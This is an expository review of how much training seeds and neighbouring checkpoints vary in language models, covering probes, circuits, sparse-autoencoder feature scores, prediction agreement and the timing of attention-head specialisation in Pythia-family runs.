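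Some of the agreement between seed noise and checkpoint noise would arise simply from how they are calculated. To measure seed noise, Heineman and colleagues first average the last 20 checkpoints of each run. If the checkpoint errors are independent, each average still contains about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22%, of the original noise. Ten runs with the same trend would therefore show a small "seed noise" proportional to their checkpoint noise. Dividing both quantities by the mean score also tends to make both larger for the hardest benchmarks, where scores are lowest. It is hard to say how much of the 0.82 and 0.86 comes from these two effects.

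The whole-run measure has a peculiarity of its own. It is the average absolute change between neighbouring checkpoints minus the average net improvement:

$$V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}| - \frac{1}{T}(y_T-y_0).$$

Here $T$ is the number of changes from one checkpoint to the next. For the six invented scores, the formula gives 0.044 − 0.024 = 0.020. It simplifies to twice the sum of all the falls, divided by $T$, and the two falls of 0.03 and 0.02 give the same 0.020. A curve that never falls gets a value of zero, even if it climbs unevenly. The measure therefore works for a benchmark score that rises slowly for most of the run, but it would miss most of the noise during the steep rise of a head's score, which is where someone studying mechanisms would need it.

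The comparison also included no internal metrics, since all of its benchmarks score answers, and it compared seeds at the end of the run. While a mechanism is forming, two seeds could easily differ by far more than neighbouring checkpoints do. If one run's head forms 3,000 steps after another's, the two scores may be 0.6 apart for a while, even though each curve is smooth.

### The directions that probes find

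Measurements inside the model are rarer and mostly take a different form. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far linguistic information shifts within the hidden states from one PolyPythias checkpoint to the next. They trained linear probes on consecutive checkpoints to predict classes such as noun or verb. Each probe has one direction in the space of hidden states for each class, and these directions span a subspace. The shift is the angle between the two probes' subspaces, which ranges from 0° when they are identical to 90° when they are perpendicular.

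The angles followed nearly the same course at all five model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.94 between sizes. They rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000 and then declined to around 20° at the end of training. This roughly follows the learning rate, which is plausible, since smaller updates should move the representations less. The early rise may also be due to the spacing of the checkpoints. The interval between them doubles each time up to step 512, so the model has more steps in which to change between measurements.

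Even a 20° turn is noticeable. For a probe with a single direction, the new direction's component perpendicular to the old one is about 36% as large as its component along it. Probe quality changed little over the same period in most tasks and model sizes, and the size of a shift did not predict whether scores would improve. Large early shifts accompanied rising scores, while much smaller late shifts in the 14M model accompanied falling scores.

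The 20° average does not by itself show checkpoint noise in the sense used so far. Angles are never negative, so steady drift and random movement back and forth can produce the same average. The check with wider gaps can also help distinguish them. If the subspace were only jittering around a fixed position, the angle between checkpoints two apart would be about as large as between neighbours. Steady drift would roughly double it for small angles.

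Part of the angle may also come from fitting the probes. Training a probe twice on the same checkpoint, from different starting points, would probably not give exactly the same subspace, especially if several directions separate the classes equally well. Most of the 20° would reflect change in the model if two such fits differed by 5°, but hardly any would if they differed by 18°. Van der Wal and colleagues do not report the angle between repeated fits, or the spacing between the checkpoints they compared.

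### Heads that lose their jobs

A metric that follows particular components can move even more. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for *circuits* at the checkpoints of the original Pythia models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. A circuit is a small part of the network that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task when the researchers corrupt everything outside it. Their four tasks included completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and completing a range of years with an end year later than the start year.

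At each checkpoint of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they estimated from scratch the importance of every connection between components, then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They also tracked individual heads in the 160M model. One head began copying the right name into the answer after about 4 billion tokens, near step 2,000, and abruptly stopped after 30 billion, near step 14,000. The main head for producing the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that function late in training, while a head in another layer began to perform it more strongly. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed during these shifts.

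Tigges and colleagues found that, despite these changes, the share of the name task's effect running through each stage of its circuit stayed stable once the circuit had formed. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. How much a metric moves therefore depends on what it tracks. The curve for one named head would collapse at step 14,000, while the curve for the strongest head in the model might dip only briefly and the accuracy curve might not dip at all. When a head loses a function it has held for 12,000 steps, that is also a real change in the run, but a difference-based noise estimate would wrongly count it as noise.

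Tigges and colleagues compared whole circuits using the Jaccard similarity, the number of components found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. Even after smoothing, the similarity fluctuated sharply for the 70M and 160M models. On the task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, large changes occurred even late in training. Unsmoothed comparisons with the final circuit showed that components entered and left the circuit throughout training, although the similarity rose overall.

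Larger models had more stable circuits by this measure, but they also had bigger circuits, and that alone raises the score. Replacing one component gives a similarity of 9/11 (0.82) in a circuit of 10 components and 49/51 (0.96) in a circuit of 50. Changes in circuit size also lower the score. If the search returns 20 components at one checkpoint and only 10 of them at the next, the similarity is 0.5, although no new components have appeared. Circuit sizes fluctuated considerably in some models, with no clear pattern.

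Some of the turnover may come from the search method rather than from changes in the models. Each search used only 70 to 200 examples and an approximate measure of importance, and it ended at a hard cut-off. A tiny change in estimated importance could therefore remove a component close to the cut-off. Repeating the search at one checkpoint with a fresh set of 70 examples would show how much turnover to expect when the model does not change. Because there was only one run per model size, it is also unclear whether the same heads would lose their functions under another seed.

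### How large estimation error can be

For some interpretability metrics, the measurement procedure contributes more variation than anything in the model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines scores for the features of *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as legal language or the names of rivers. Since there may be many thousands of features, researchers have one language model describe each one from text that activates it, and another judge how well the description fits.

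Van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. They kept both models fixed, so they tested only the measurement. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. They also compared autoencoder designs.

One of the four metrics is the simulation score. The judging model reads only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For Pythia-160M, redrawing the example passages from the same corpus accounted for 59% of the total variance in this score. The design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%, although many papers use such scores to compare designs.

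To see what this means for a single feature, take the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time, and 0 if two scores of one feature are no more alike than the scores of two different features. Across redraws on Pythia-160M, the simulation score had an estimated ICC of −0.02, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Detection, in which the judging model picks out the passages that activate the feature, reached 0.18. The best metric in this test reached 0.35, below the 0.5 that van der Ben and colleagues treat as the minimum. Changing only the wording of the description affected the scores much less, and simulation had an ICC of 0.86.

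Average scores can hide errors in the scores of individual features. If the errors for 250 features are independent, their average has an error about 16 times smaller than that of a single feature ($\sqrt{250} \approx 16$). Van der Ben and colleagues found fairly steady averages in most conditions. But for the simulation and detection scores, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another at close to the chance level, which is 0.4 shared features on average for two random selections of ten out of 250. A curve of the average score over training might therefore be usable even when a curve for one chosen feature is mostly measurement error.

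The results for different corpora are harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to program code may deserve a different score on code than on Wikipedia. Average simulation scores on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora. Van der Ben and colleagues note that the top ten also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar general text, so specialisation is probably not the whole explanation. They describe the variance shares as approximate. They also tested only one layer per model and used the same judging model throughout, so the figures may well differ in other settings.

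Averaging repeated draws can reduce the error if the scores contain some stable signal. For independent draws, the mean of $k$ scores has a reliability of $k\,\mathrm{ICC}/(1+(k-1)\,\mathrm{ICC})$. At an ICC of 0.18, a detection score would need about 14 draws per feature to reach 0.75, and a training curve would need that many at every checkpoint. The simulation score's estimated ICC is indistinguishable from zero, so there is no evidence that any practical number of draws would be enough. Using the same passages at every checkpoint would make the curve smoother without removing the error, and a feature's strongest examples can change as the model learns.

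## How much do predictions and representations differ between seeds?

The measured difference between two runs with different seeds depends on what a researcher compares. The runs can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. Probes can detect the same grammatical information in both, even when the coordinates of their hidden states barely match.

### Equal scores from different answers

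Van der Wal and colleagues tested the ten PolyPythias runs at each size on eight benchmarks. Accuracy depended little on the seed, except in two of the 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4. On four of the benchmarks, including ARC Challenge, models of every size stayed at chance, so their similar scores are not evidence of stable learning. On the other benchmarks, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, and it fell most in the smallest models. This drop appears in the median over ten seeds, so it is part of the mean curve, although someone with only one run could easily have mistaken it for noise.

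Average scores over a broad set of tasks vary less between runs than scores on narrow tests. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three ordinary 3-billion-parameter runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tasks, but their scores on BLiMP spanned 1.6 points. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a slightly altered ungrammatical one.

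*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) breaks such grammar tests down much further, into 34 × 96 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and experimental configuration, with three seeds each. It converts the accuracy $a$, in percent, into a learning score

$$L = \frac{g\left(\frac{a-50}{5}\right)-g(-10)}{g(10)-g(-10)}, \qquad g(x)=\log(1+e^x),$$

and subtracts the lowest of the three scores from the highest. The median difference was 0.020 and the 90th percentile was 0.160. Well above chance, one percentage point of accuracy changes $L$ by about 0.02, so these figures correspond to roughly one point and eight points. Below chance the formula is nearly flat, and runs at 20% and 30% would differ by only 0.002. Some of the low median may therefore come from phenomena that the models had not learned at all.

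To see whether runs agree on individual questions, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same option and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each model chooses each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. They compared every run with seed 0, the original Pythia run of that size. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training.

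If every question has four options and the models choose all four equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option on 62.5% of questions. Two models with this kappa could each score 50% and differ on 37.5% of their answers. Two models that each score 50% but whose right and wrong answers are unrelated would agree on only a third of questions, a kappa of 0.11.

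All nine comparisons use seed 0 as the reference run, so an unusual seed 0 would skew all of them. At 14M and 31M, kappa may also reflect the possible difference in corpus between seed 0 and the new runs.

### Why early agreement can be high

Runs agree most at step 1,000, when the models have only just begun to answer better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that this is because all the models start out with the same wrong default answer.

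The default has to vary from question to question, because if both models always chose option A, $p_o$ and $p_e$ would both be 1 and kappa would be undefined. The scoring method makes this variation possible. On ARC, for example, the evaluation software compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option. If a question asked what plants absorb from the air to make sugar, with the options "carbon dioxide", "water", "argon" and "chlorophyll", a model that knows little beyond word frequencies would probably choose "water". Every run learns word frequencies early and from the same corpus, so every run would make the same mistake, which counts as agreement in kappa.

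Van der Wal and colleagues also computed kappa between each run's checkpoints and its own final checkpoint, and the results fit this explanation. This self-consistency was about 0.5 at step 1,000, so a run's answers matched other runs' answers at that step more closely than its own final answers. Many of the answers that runs shared at that step later changed. Self-consistency stayed level until step 10,000 and then rose until the end of training, while agreement between seeds did not, so each run moved toward its final answers, but these partly differed between runs.

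The default-answer explanation is still a hypothesis. A researcher could test it by comparing the early answers with those of a model based only on word frequencies, or by computing agreement separately for the questions that both runs get wrong.

### Measures of gender bias

The spread between seeds was much wider for gender bias. Van der Wal and colleagues used three benchmarks. The gender-agreement part of BLiMP covers agreement such as that between a name and a pronoun. CrowS-Pairs pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped version and scores how often the model prefers the stereotyped one. Simple Co-occurrence Bias uses templates to compare the probabilities of words such as "man" and "woman". Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn gender agreement and shifted suddenly towards male words on the templates.

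Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the large variance to unreliable benchmarks, with too few or poorly made items, rather than to real differences in bias between the runs. This is plausible, since the estimation error alone would be about 3 points with 250 sentence pairs. Templates could add to the problem, because a small change in the relative probability of "man" and "woman" can flip many nearly identical items at once.

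But they did not test this explanation, and real differences between runs would produce the same results. Scoring the runs on two halves of each benchmark, as Jordan did with image classifiers, could distinguish between the two explanations.

### Comparing whole predictions

Kappa records only which option comes out on top. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the full probability distributions over the next token, for the same five PolyPythias sizes. For two runs $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and a preceding text $c$, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

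$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_{v} p_\theta(v\mid c)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v\mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(v\mid c)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If only two tokens were possible and one run gave them 0.8 and 0.2 while the other gave them 0.5 each, the divergence would be 0.19 in one direction and 0.22 in the other, using natural logarithms. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged over pairs of runs and over contexts covering 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set, which is little more than two of the sequences that Pythia models train on. They call the negative of this average *convergence*.

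They used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which give ten pairs per size, and checkpoints whose steps roughly double each time. The curves have four phases:

- Until about step 16, all runs give nearly equal probability to every token, and the divergence between them hardly changes. Fehlauer and colleagues point to the tiny learning rates at the start of the warm-up as a possible reason.
- From about step 16 to step 256, the runs become much more similar. Each is learning how common the tokens are, largely regardless of context, and the frequencies are the same for all of them.
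- From about step 256 to step 2,000, the runs diverge sharply as they begin to use the context.
- After about step 2,000, they slowly become more similar again. Larger models do so faster, and the smallest finish about as far apart as they began.

The boundaries are approximate. The analysis includes steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 but none in between, so the true turning point could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

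The runs were closest in KL divergence around step 256, but kappa peaked around step 1,000, when the distributions were already moving apart. These results are compatible because two runs can give quite different probabilities to four answers and still rank the same one first. The kappa measurement also used benchmark questions, while the KL measurement used ordinary passages. When Fehlauer and colleagues applied KL divergence to the sentence pairs in BLiMP, the curves had broadly the same phases as on ordinary text.

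It is less clear why the divergence stops growing near step 2,000. The models get better at using distant context at about that time, a sign that induction heads are forming. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training. But the learning rate also peaks around then, and they acknowledge that the warm-up may affect the phases. The three smallest models share a learning rate and still differ in how far they converge, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation. Separating the two causes would require runs with the same data and a longer or shorter warm-up.

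### How runs can grow apart while each improves

During the sharp divergence, the loss kept falling for every model size. Runs can approach the same target without approaching each other, because they can take different routes. Suppose there are only two contexts, A and B, and in both the next token is $x$ with true probability 0.9 and $y$ otherwise. Run 1 learns context A first, and run 2 learns B first.

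| Stage | Run 1's probability of $x$ in A and B | Run 2's probability of $x$ in A and B | Average loss of each run | KL between the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither context learned | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One context learned | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Both contexts learned | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 |

Both runs improve at every stage, but the divergence between them rises from zero and then falls back to zero. Real runs have millions of contexts to learn, and small models may never learn some of them, which would explain why their predictions continue to differ between seeds.

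The same reasoning applies to a mechanism's curve. A wide gap between two seeds in the middle of training could mean that they learn the same things in a different order or that they are heading for different solutions. Distinguishing the two requires later checkpoints.

### Common and rare tokens

Fehlauer and colleagues also sorted the positions in their sample by the actual next token. Where that token was frequent, the runs stayed fairly similar through the sharp divergence. Where it was rare, they moved much further apart, and by the end of training they disagreed more than they had at initialisation. Function words such as determiners and prepositions behaved like frequent tokens, while nouns, adjectives and verbs diverged more. Function words are also frequent, so Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a single regression on token frequency, part of speech and model size, and frequency still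 had a clear effect.

The divergence at a position covers the whole vocabulary, not just the token that came next. The result for rare tokens therefore means that runs disagree in places where a rare token follows. The next token in these places is often hard to predict because many continuations are reasonable. Runs tend to disagree very little where the next token finishes a word. Among the listed examples, the divergence is only 0.013 for "ptions", as in "options", but 2.87 for "LEY".

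It is somewhat unclear which tokens are rare, because the main text of the paper says the frequency counts come from the Pile's validation set, but the appendix says they come from the evaluation sample. In a sample of 4,662 tokens, many ordinary words would occur only once.

The choice of test text therefore affects how much a mechanism appears to vary between seeds. Runs will look more alike on a test built from common words than on one built from names or technical terms.

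### The outlier among the five seeds

At 410M, the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used include seed 3. Van der Wal and colleagues identified this run as one of two outliers of that size, with spikes in the training loss and unusually low final accuracy. Fehlauer and colleagues do not mention that it was identified as an outlier.

Seed 3 belongs to four of the ten pairs. If the divergence in those four were twice that of the other six, the average would be 40% too high. Such an outlier would probably not undermine the finding that larger models reconverge faster, because it should make the 410M runs look less alike, and the trend with size might be even stronger without it. It would matter more for the comparison of different kinds of nouns and verbs, which uses only the 410M model. Repeating the analysis without seed 3 would be easy because the checkpoints are public. No direct replication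 of the KL curves seems to have appeared in 2026.

### Consistency across architectures

Michaelov and colleagues found much closer agreement among their 18 Parc models, which cover three architectures with six seeds each. They took nearly 78,000 sentences from the web, excluded any that appeared in the training data, and recorded the log-probability that each model gave to one word in each sentence. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between any two models was at least 0.93, even between a transformer and a recurrent model with different seeds.

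The study also found similarities between the models. A regression with three predictors (a word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context) explained up to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities. The weight on word frequency rose first, then fell while the weight on the four-word context rose, and finally both levelled off. This order was the same for every seed and architecture, including in the PolyPythias and Stanford GPT-2 runs. The timing varied more between families of models. Models trained on OpenWebText generally reached each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models, although each of their steps contained a quarter as many tokens.

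This need not contradict the sharp divergence in PolyPythias, because log-probability correlation and KL divergence measure different things. Word frequencies vary enormously, so any two models that have learned them will have strongly correlated log-probabilities. In an extreme case given by Fehlauer and colleagues, two models have learned only word frequencies, but one makes far more confident predictions than the other. Their log-probabilities correlate almost perfectly, although their KL divergence can be large. Conversely, two untrained models both predict close to equal probabilities, so their divergence is small, but their tiny random deviations from equal probabilities are nearly uncorrelated.

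Models can also disagree considerably despite a correlation of 0.93. If the log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 3, a prediction of one model's value from another's would typically be off by about $3\sqrt{1-0.93^2} \approx 1.1$, or a factor of three in the probability. The Parc runs are too short to show whether the architectures would still agree after the long later part of training, in which PolyPythias runs settle on partly different answers.

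### What probes find in every run

Beneath the predictions, van der Wal and colleagues looked for linguistic information in the hidden states. They trained probes for seven tasks: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, named entities, semantic tags, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), sentiment and topic. Besides macro-F1, they measured how easily a probe can extract the information. Their measure is the *codelength*,

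$$\ell = \text{prediction loss} + \mathrm{KL}(\text{trained probe} \,\|\, \text{simple default probe}),$$

which is roughly the amount of information needed to specify the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The first term covers the probe's mistakes and the second the complexity of the probe itself. The *codelength ratio* divides $\ell$ at a checkpoint by its value for the untrained model at step 0. A value near 0 means that a simple probe makes few mistakes, and a value of 1 means no improvement over random hidden states.

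Both measures began to improve around step 1,000 and were close to their final values by step 10,000, although the smallest models' scores later declined on some tasks. The final codelength ratio was similar at all model sizes for grammatical tasks, but for tasks about meaning it was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the models above 100 million parameters.

Van der Wal and colleagues report that curves from different model sizes have an average correlation of 0.99 for macro-F1 and 0.98 for the codelength ratio. To calculate these averages, they joined each model's curves for all seven tasks into one long series, correlated the series for each pair of sizes, and averaged over the seeds. These correlations compare sizes, so they don't directly measure how well seeds agree.

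They are also less impressive than they look, because a shared rise produces a high correlation by itself. Let two curves follow the same trend and add a deviation to each, with the deviations unrelated. On average, the correlation is then about

$$r \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{trend}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{trend}}^2+\sigma_{\text{dev}}^2}.$$

Scores that climb steadily from 0.1 to 0.8 have a standard deviation of 0.20. If two curves share only this climb, and each deviates from it independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, their correlation $r$ is 0.99. With deviations of 0.05, $r$ is still 0.94. Pooling the tasks raises $r$ further, because tasks with consistently high scores and tasks with consistently low scores would create a correlation even if every curve were flat across sizes.

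A high correlation can also hide differences in timing. If the curve for a head jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through 100 checkpoints in one run and three checkpoints later in another, the two curves still correlate at 0.94. For a study of when mechanisms form, that delay might be the main result. Subtracting the average curve before correlating would show whether runs share more than the trend, but the difference between runs at each step is easier to interpret. Van der Wal and colleagues plot the standard deviation across seeds around each probe curve, and those bands are better evidence of stability between seeds than the 0.99 correlation.

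### The same information in different coordinates

Van der Wal and colleagues trained new probes for every run, so similar scores mean that the same information is available in each run, but not necessarily encoded in the same directions. If every hidden state in a model were rotated in the same way, a new linear probe could score exactly as before, but a probe taken from another run would fail.

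McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine Pythia-70M runs. A sparse autoencoder trained on the hidden states of one run reconstructed those of another worse than a constant guess would have. McCann then used a batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two runs' hidden states. With that single rotation applied, the autoencoder worked almost as well as it did on the run it was trained on. The rotations were large and had nearly the same properties as random rotations.

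Standard comparisons had missed the problem. Researchers usually compare the directions that two autoencoders use to write their features back into the hidden state, and by this measure 98% of features matched across seeds. A random rotation should seemingly have separated those directions too, so the high match needs a separate explanation, perhaps in how the autoencoders were initialised. The preprint is by a single independent researcher and covers only the 70M models and a tiny transformer trained on brackets.

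The coordinates are probably not completely random, as individual axes seem to be slightly aligned across runs. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared the axes of Pythia-160M with those of twelve other models, one of which differed only in its seed. The average alignment score was 0.27, and a full random rotation lowered it to 0.25. The drop was tiny, but it occurred in all twelve pairs. This alignment is far too weak for a probe or a feature to transfer from one seed to another without aligning the models first. For the same reason, the subspace angles that van der Wal and colleagues measured between checkpoints would mean little between seeds.

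Comparisons that do not depend on coordinates show more agreement. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses centred kernel alignment, a similarity score for two sets of hidden states that stays the same if either set is rotated. It computes the score for every pair of layers within a run. After 10 billion tokens, the resulting patterns were very similar across three seeds. But these runs started from layers that had already been trained on symbolic data. If all three received the same layers, they shared most of their initial parameters, and the result is weak evidence about runs that start from scratch.

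*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) covers all fifty ordinary PolyPythias runs. It summarises each run's attention as one value per token of a document, removes the effect of position, and compares the result with the average of the other nine runs of the same size. Agreement was 0.78 at 14M parameters, 0.87 at 31M, 0.91 at 70M, 0.95 at 160M and 0.94 at 410M. The slight drop at 410M could be due to the two outlier runs.

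An average of nine runs is smoother than any one of them, so these figures overstate how well two individual runs agree. If the score behaves like a correlation and all pairs are equally similar, the agreement $r$ with the average of $k$ others is related to the agreement $\rho$ between two runs by

$$r = \frac{\rho\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

By this formula, two 14M runs would agree at about 0.65 and two 160M runs at about 0.91. The formula also fits a comparison of 67 models in the same work, where two models agreed at 0.75 and one model agreed with the other 66 at 0.86, as the formula predicts. So the larger runs distribute attention over a text in much the same way, whichever seed they start from. A per-token summary like this doesn't show whether the same heads are responsible, or whether they formed at the same time.

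## Do attention heads specialise at the same time and place in every run?

In each of the nine new 14M PolyPythias runs, some attention head learns to attend to the previous token at about the same point in training. But the head's index, and often its layer, differs from run to run. To compare when and where heads specialise, a researcher first has to decide which heads correspond across runs.

### Why head numbers do not carry over

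The heads of a layer work in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs. For token $i$, the sum is

$$o_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\le i} A_h(i,j)\,W_h\,x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ that the layer receives, $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention weight, and the matrix $W_h$ determines what head $h$ passes on. The order of the terms makes no difference to a sum. If someone exchanges heads 1 and 3 together with all their parameters, the model computes the same function as before. Four heads have 24 possible orders, so the six layers of a 14M model can be rearranged in $24^6$, or about 191 million, equivalent ways.

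Training gives no head number an advantage, because the initial parameters of every head in a layer come from the same distribution. In a model with four heads per layer, if exactly one head in layer 3 has a given role in each of two runs, it will have the same number in both only a quarter of the time. Layers are not interchangeable in this way, because layer 4 works on the output of layer 3. Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is, but that a head's layer could well be similar across models.

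Averaging by head number can therefore be misleading. Suppose that in four runs the previous-token head is head 1 once, head 3 twice and head 4 once, and that it always scores 0.8 while every other head scores 0.1. The averages for heads 1 to 4 are then 0.28, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.28, as if three heads were partly specialised, when each run has one fully specialised head.

Matching heads by their parameters would give a lot of weight to heads that do almost nothing. In the tiny transformer that McCann trained on brackets, removing either of two heads changed the loss by less than 0.0001, although the matrices that determine their output were about as large as those of useful heads. Training does not push the parameters of such heads towards a common form, and they account for a substantial part of the difference in parameters between seeds but almost none of the difference in predictions. Most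 comparisons instead match heads by testing what they do or by comparing their attention patterns.

### One type of head in 36 runs

Trott measured the average share of attention that a head gives to the previous token (the $R_h$ defined earlier). He ran sentences from ten English stories through nine seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M) at 16 checkpoints, and took the highest score of any head in the model. The curves start above zero because a head that spreads its attention evenly still gives the token before position $i$ a weight of $1/i$, which averages 0.14 over a sentence of 20 tokens.

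At every size, the score began to climb around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variance, and its shape suggests that the climb began between steps 512 and 2,000. Two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for two runs of different sizes.

Two runs with different seeds start from different parameters and, by step 1,000, have trained on almost entirely different text, so this agreement is a real regularity. Its cause is less clear, but the learning-rate warm-up that all the runs share may play a part, as it may for the phases in the KL divergence.

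The standard deviations Trott gives for these correlations, 0.04 within a size and 0.003 across sizes, look odd. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a spread of 0.04 around an average of 0.99 requires a few pairs far below the rest. If one stray run correlated at only 0.82 with the other eight runs of its size, and all other pairs were near 1, the 144 pairs would have this average and spread. Alternatively, the paper may have swapped the two figures.

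Trott also found that larger models had an earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. Part of this may come from taking the maximum over 24 heads in the 14M model and 384 in the 410M model. On average, the largest of 24 draws from a normal distribution is about two standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 384 is about three. With more heads, the best one will tend to score higher and pass any threshold sooner, even if the typical head develops in the same way. Comparing the best of 24 randomly chosen heads at each size would remove this advantage.

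The 14M runs form a tight group of their own, while at larger sizes the differences between seeds are larger relative to the differences between sizes. Trott arranged all the runs on a plane so that runs with similar curves lay near each other, then divided the average distance between the centres of different sizes by the average distance of runs from their own centre. The ratio was 11.4 for 14M, 3.4 for 70M, 2.4 for 160M and 4.0 for 410M.

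### Where the heads form

The location of the strongest previous-token heads varied more. In the 14M runs, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4. Across model sizes, they were in the middle layers, but their relative depths showed only limited agreement.

Specialising in layer 3 or 4 is still far from random. If the layer in each of nine runs were chosen at random from the six, all nine would fall within some pair of neighbouring layers less than once in 3,900 tries. In these small models, changing the seed seems to shift the location between two adjacent layers and hardly ever any further.

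The conclusions about location also depend on the measure. When Trott repeated the analysis using the ratio between a head's attention to the previous token and its attention to the current token, the results about location changed but those about timing did not. Scores of this kind describe which tokens a head attends to, and Trott stresses that they don't prove what the head contributes to the predictions.

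A one-layer shift in a previous-token head can change where an induction head can form, because the induction head uses information that a previous-token head in an earlier layer has moved. If the only previous-token head in a six-layer model is in layer 3, an induction head that depends on it can form in layers 4, 5 or 6. If the previous-token head is in layer 4, only layers 5 and 6 are possible. A claim such as "the induction head forms in layer 4" could therefore fail in a second run because the previous-token head formed one layer higher.

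### The same runs at all 154 checkpoints

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott followed a related behaviour through every saved checkpoint of the nine 14M runs. They used pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured each head's attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. They also measured how well the distance between the ambiguous word's two hidden states predicted people's judgements of how related the two meanings are, using $R^2$, the share of variance explained.

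Both measurements changed sharply at similar checkpoints in all nine runs. The largest changes in attention occurred between steps 1,000 and 2,000, regardless of which layer the strongest head was in. That head was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. Nine runs are too few to estimate this proportion precisely. If the head was in layer 3 in five of the nine, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion is about 21% to 86%.

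This does not independently confirm Trott's result, because the runs are the same and the heads may be too. In the test sentences, the helpful word always comes directly before the ambiguous one, so a previous-token head gets a high score. For the original 14M run, Rivière and Trott checked this by inserting a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One strong head in layer 3 kept attending to "friendly", but the other, which had the highest score on the original sentences, mostly moved to "of". They did not repeat the check for the other seeds, so the strongest head could be a previous-token head in one run and a more selective head in another.

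The original run also provides some causal evidence, which attention scores lack. Rivière and Trott disabled these two heads by zeroing the parameters that control their attention. This reduced $R^2$ by about 0.03 more than disabling two other heads in the same layer, a substantial loss given that the model's $R^2$ reaches only 0.15. Within this single run, removing one of the two heads did more harm early in training, and removing the other did more harm later.

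Choosing a fixed layer can create a similar problem. Rivière and Trott normally used the layer that performed best at the end of training, which for the 14M model was layer 3. Its $R^2$ dipped between steps 5,000 and 50,000. When they took the best layer at each step instead, the curve became somewhat smoother, although its overall shape stayed the same. Some invented values illustrate what may have happened:

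| Step | $R^2$ in layer 3 | $R^2$ in layer 4 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 20,000 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 143,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Layer 3 loses 0.05 by step 20,000, but the model as a whole loses only 0.02 because layer 4 has partly taken over. Following only layer 3 would therefore overstate the model's decline. The best-layer curve is biased upward, because the maximum of several noisy values is too high on average, especially when the layers are nearly equal. It makes sense to plot both the layer 3 curve and the best-layer curve.

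Measuring a fixed layer is even riskier when comparing seeds. If the strongest head is in layer 3 and scores 0.7 in five of nine runs, but the highest score in layer 3 is only 0.2 in the other four, the average for layer 3 is 0.48, which is not close to the value in any run.

### Onsets between two checkpoints

Rivière and Trott's 154 checkpoints are hardly a stricter test of this event's timing than Trott's 16. The full set has checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 and none in between, so all the extra checkpoints come after most of the change has happened.

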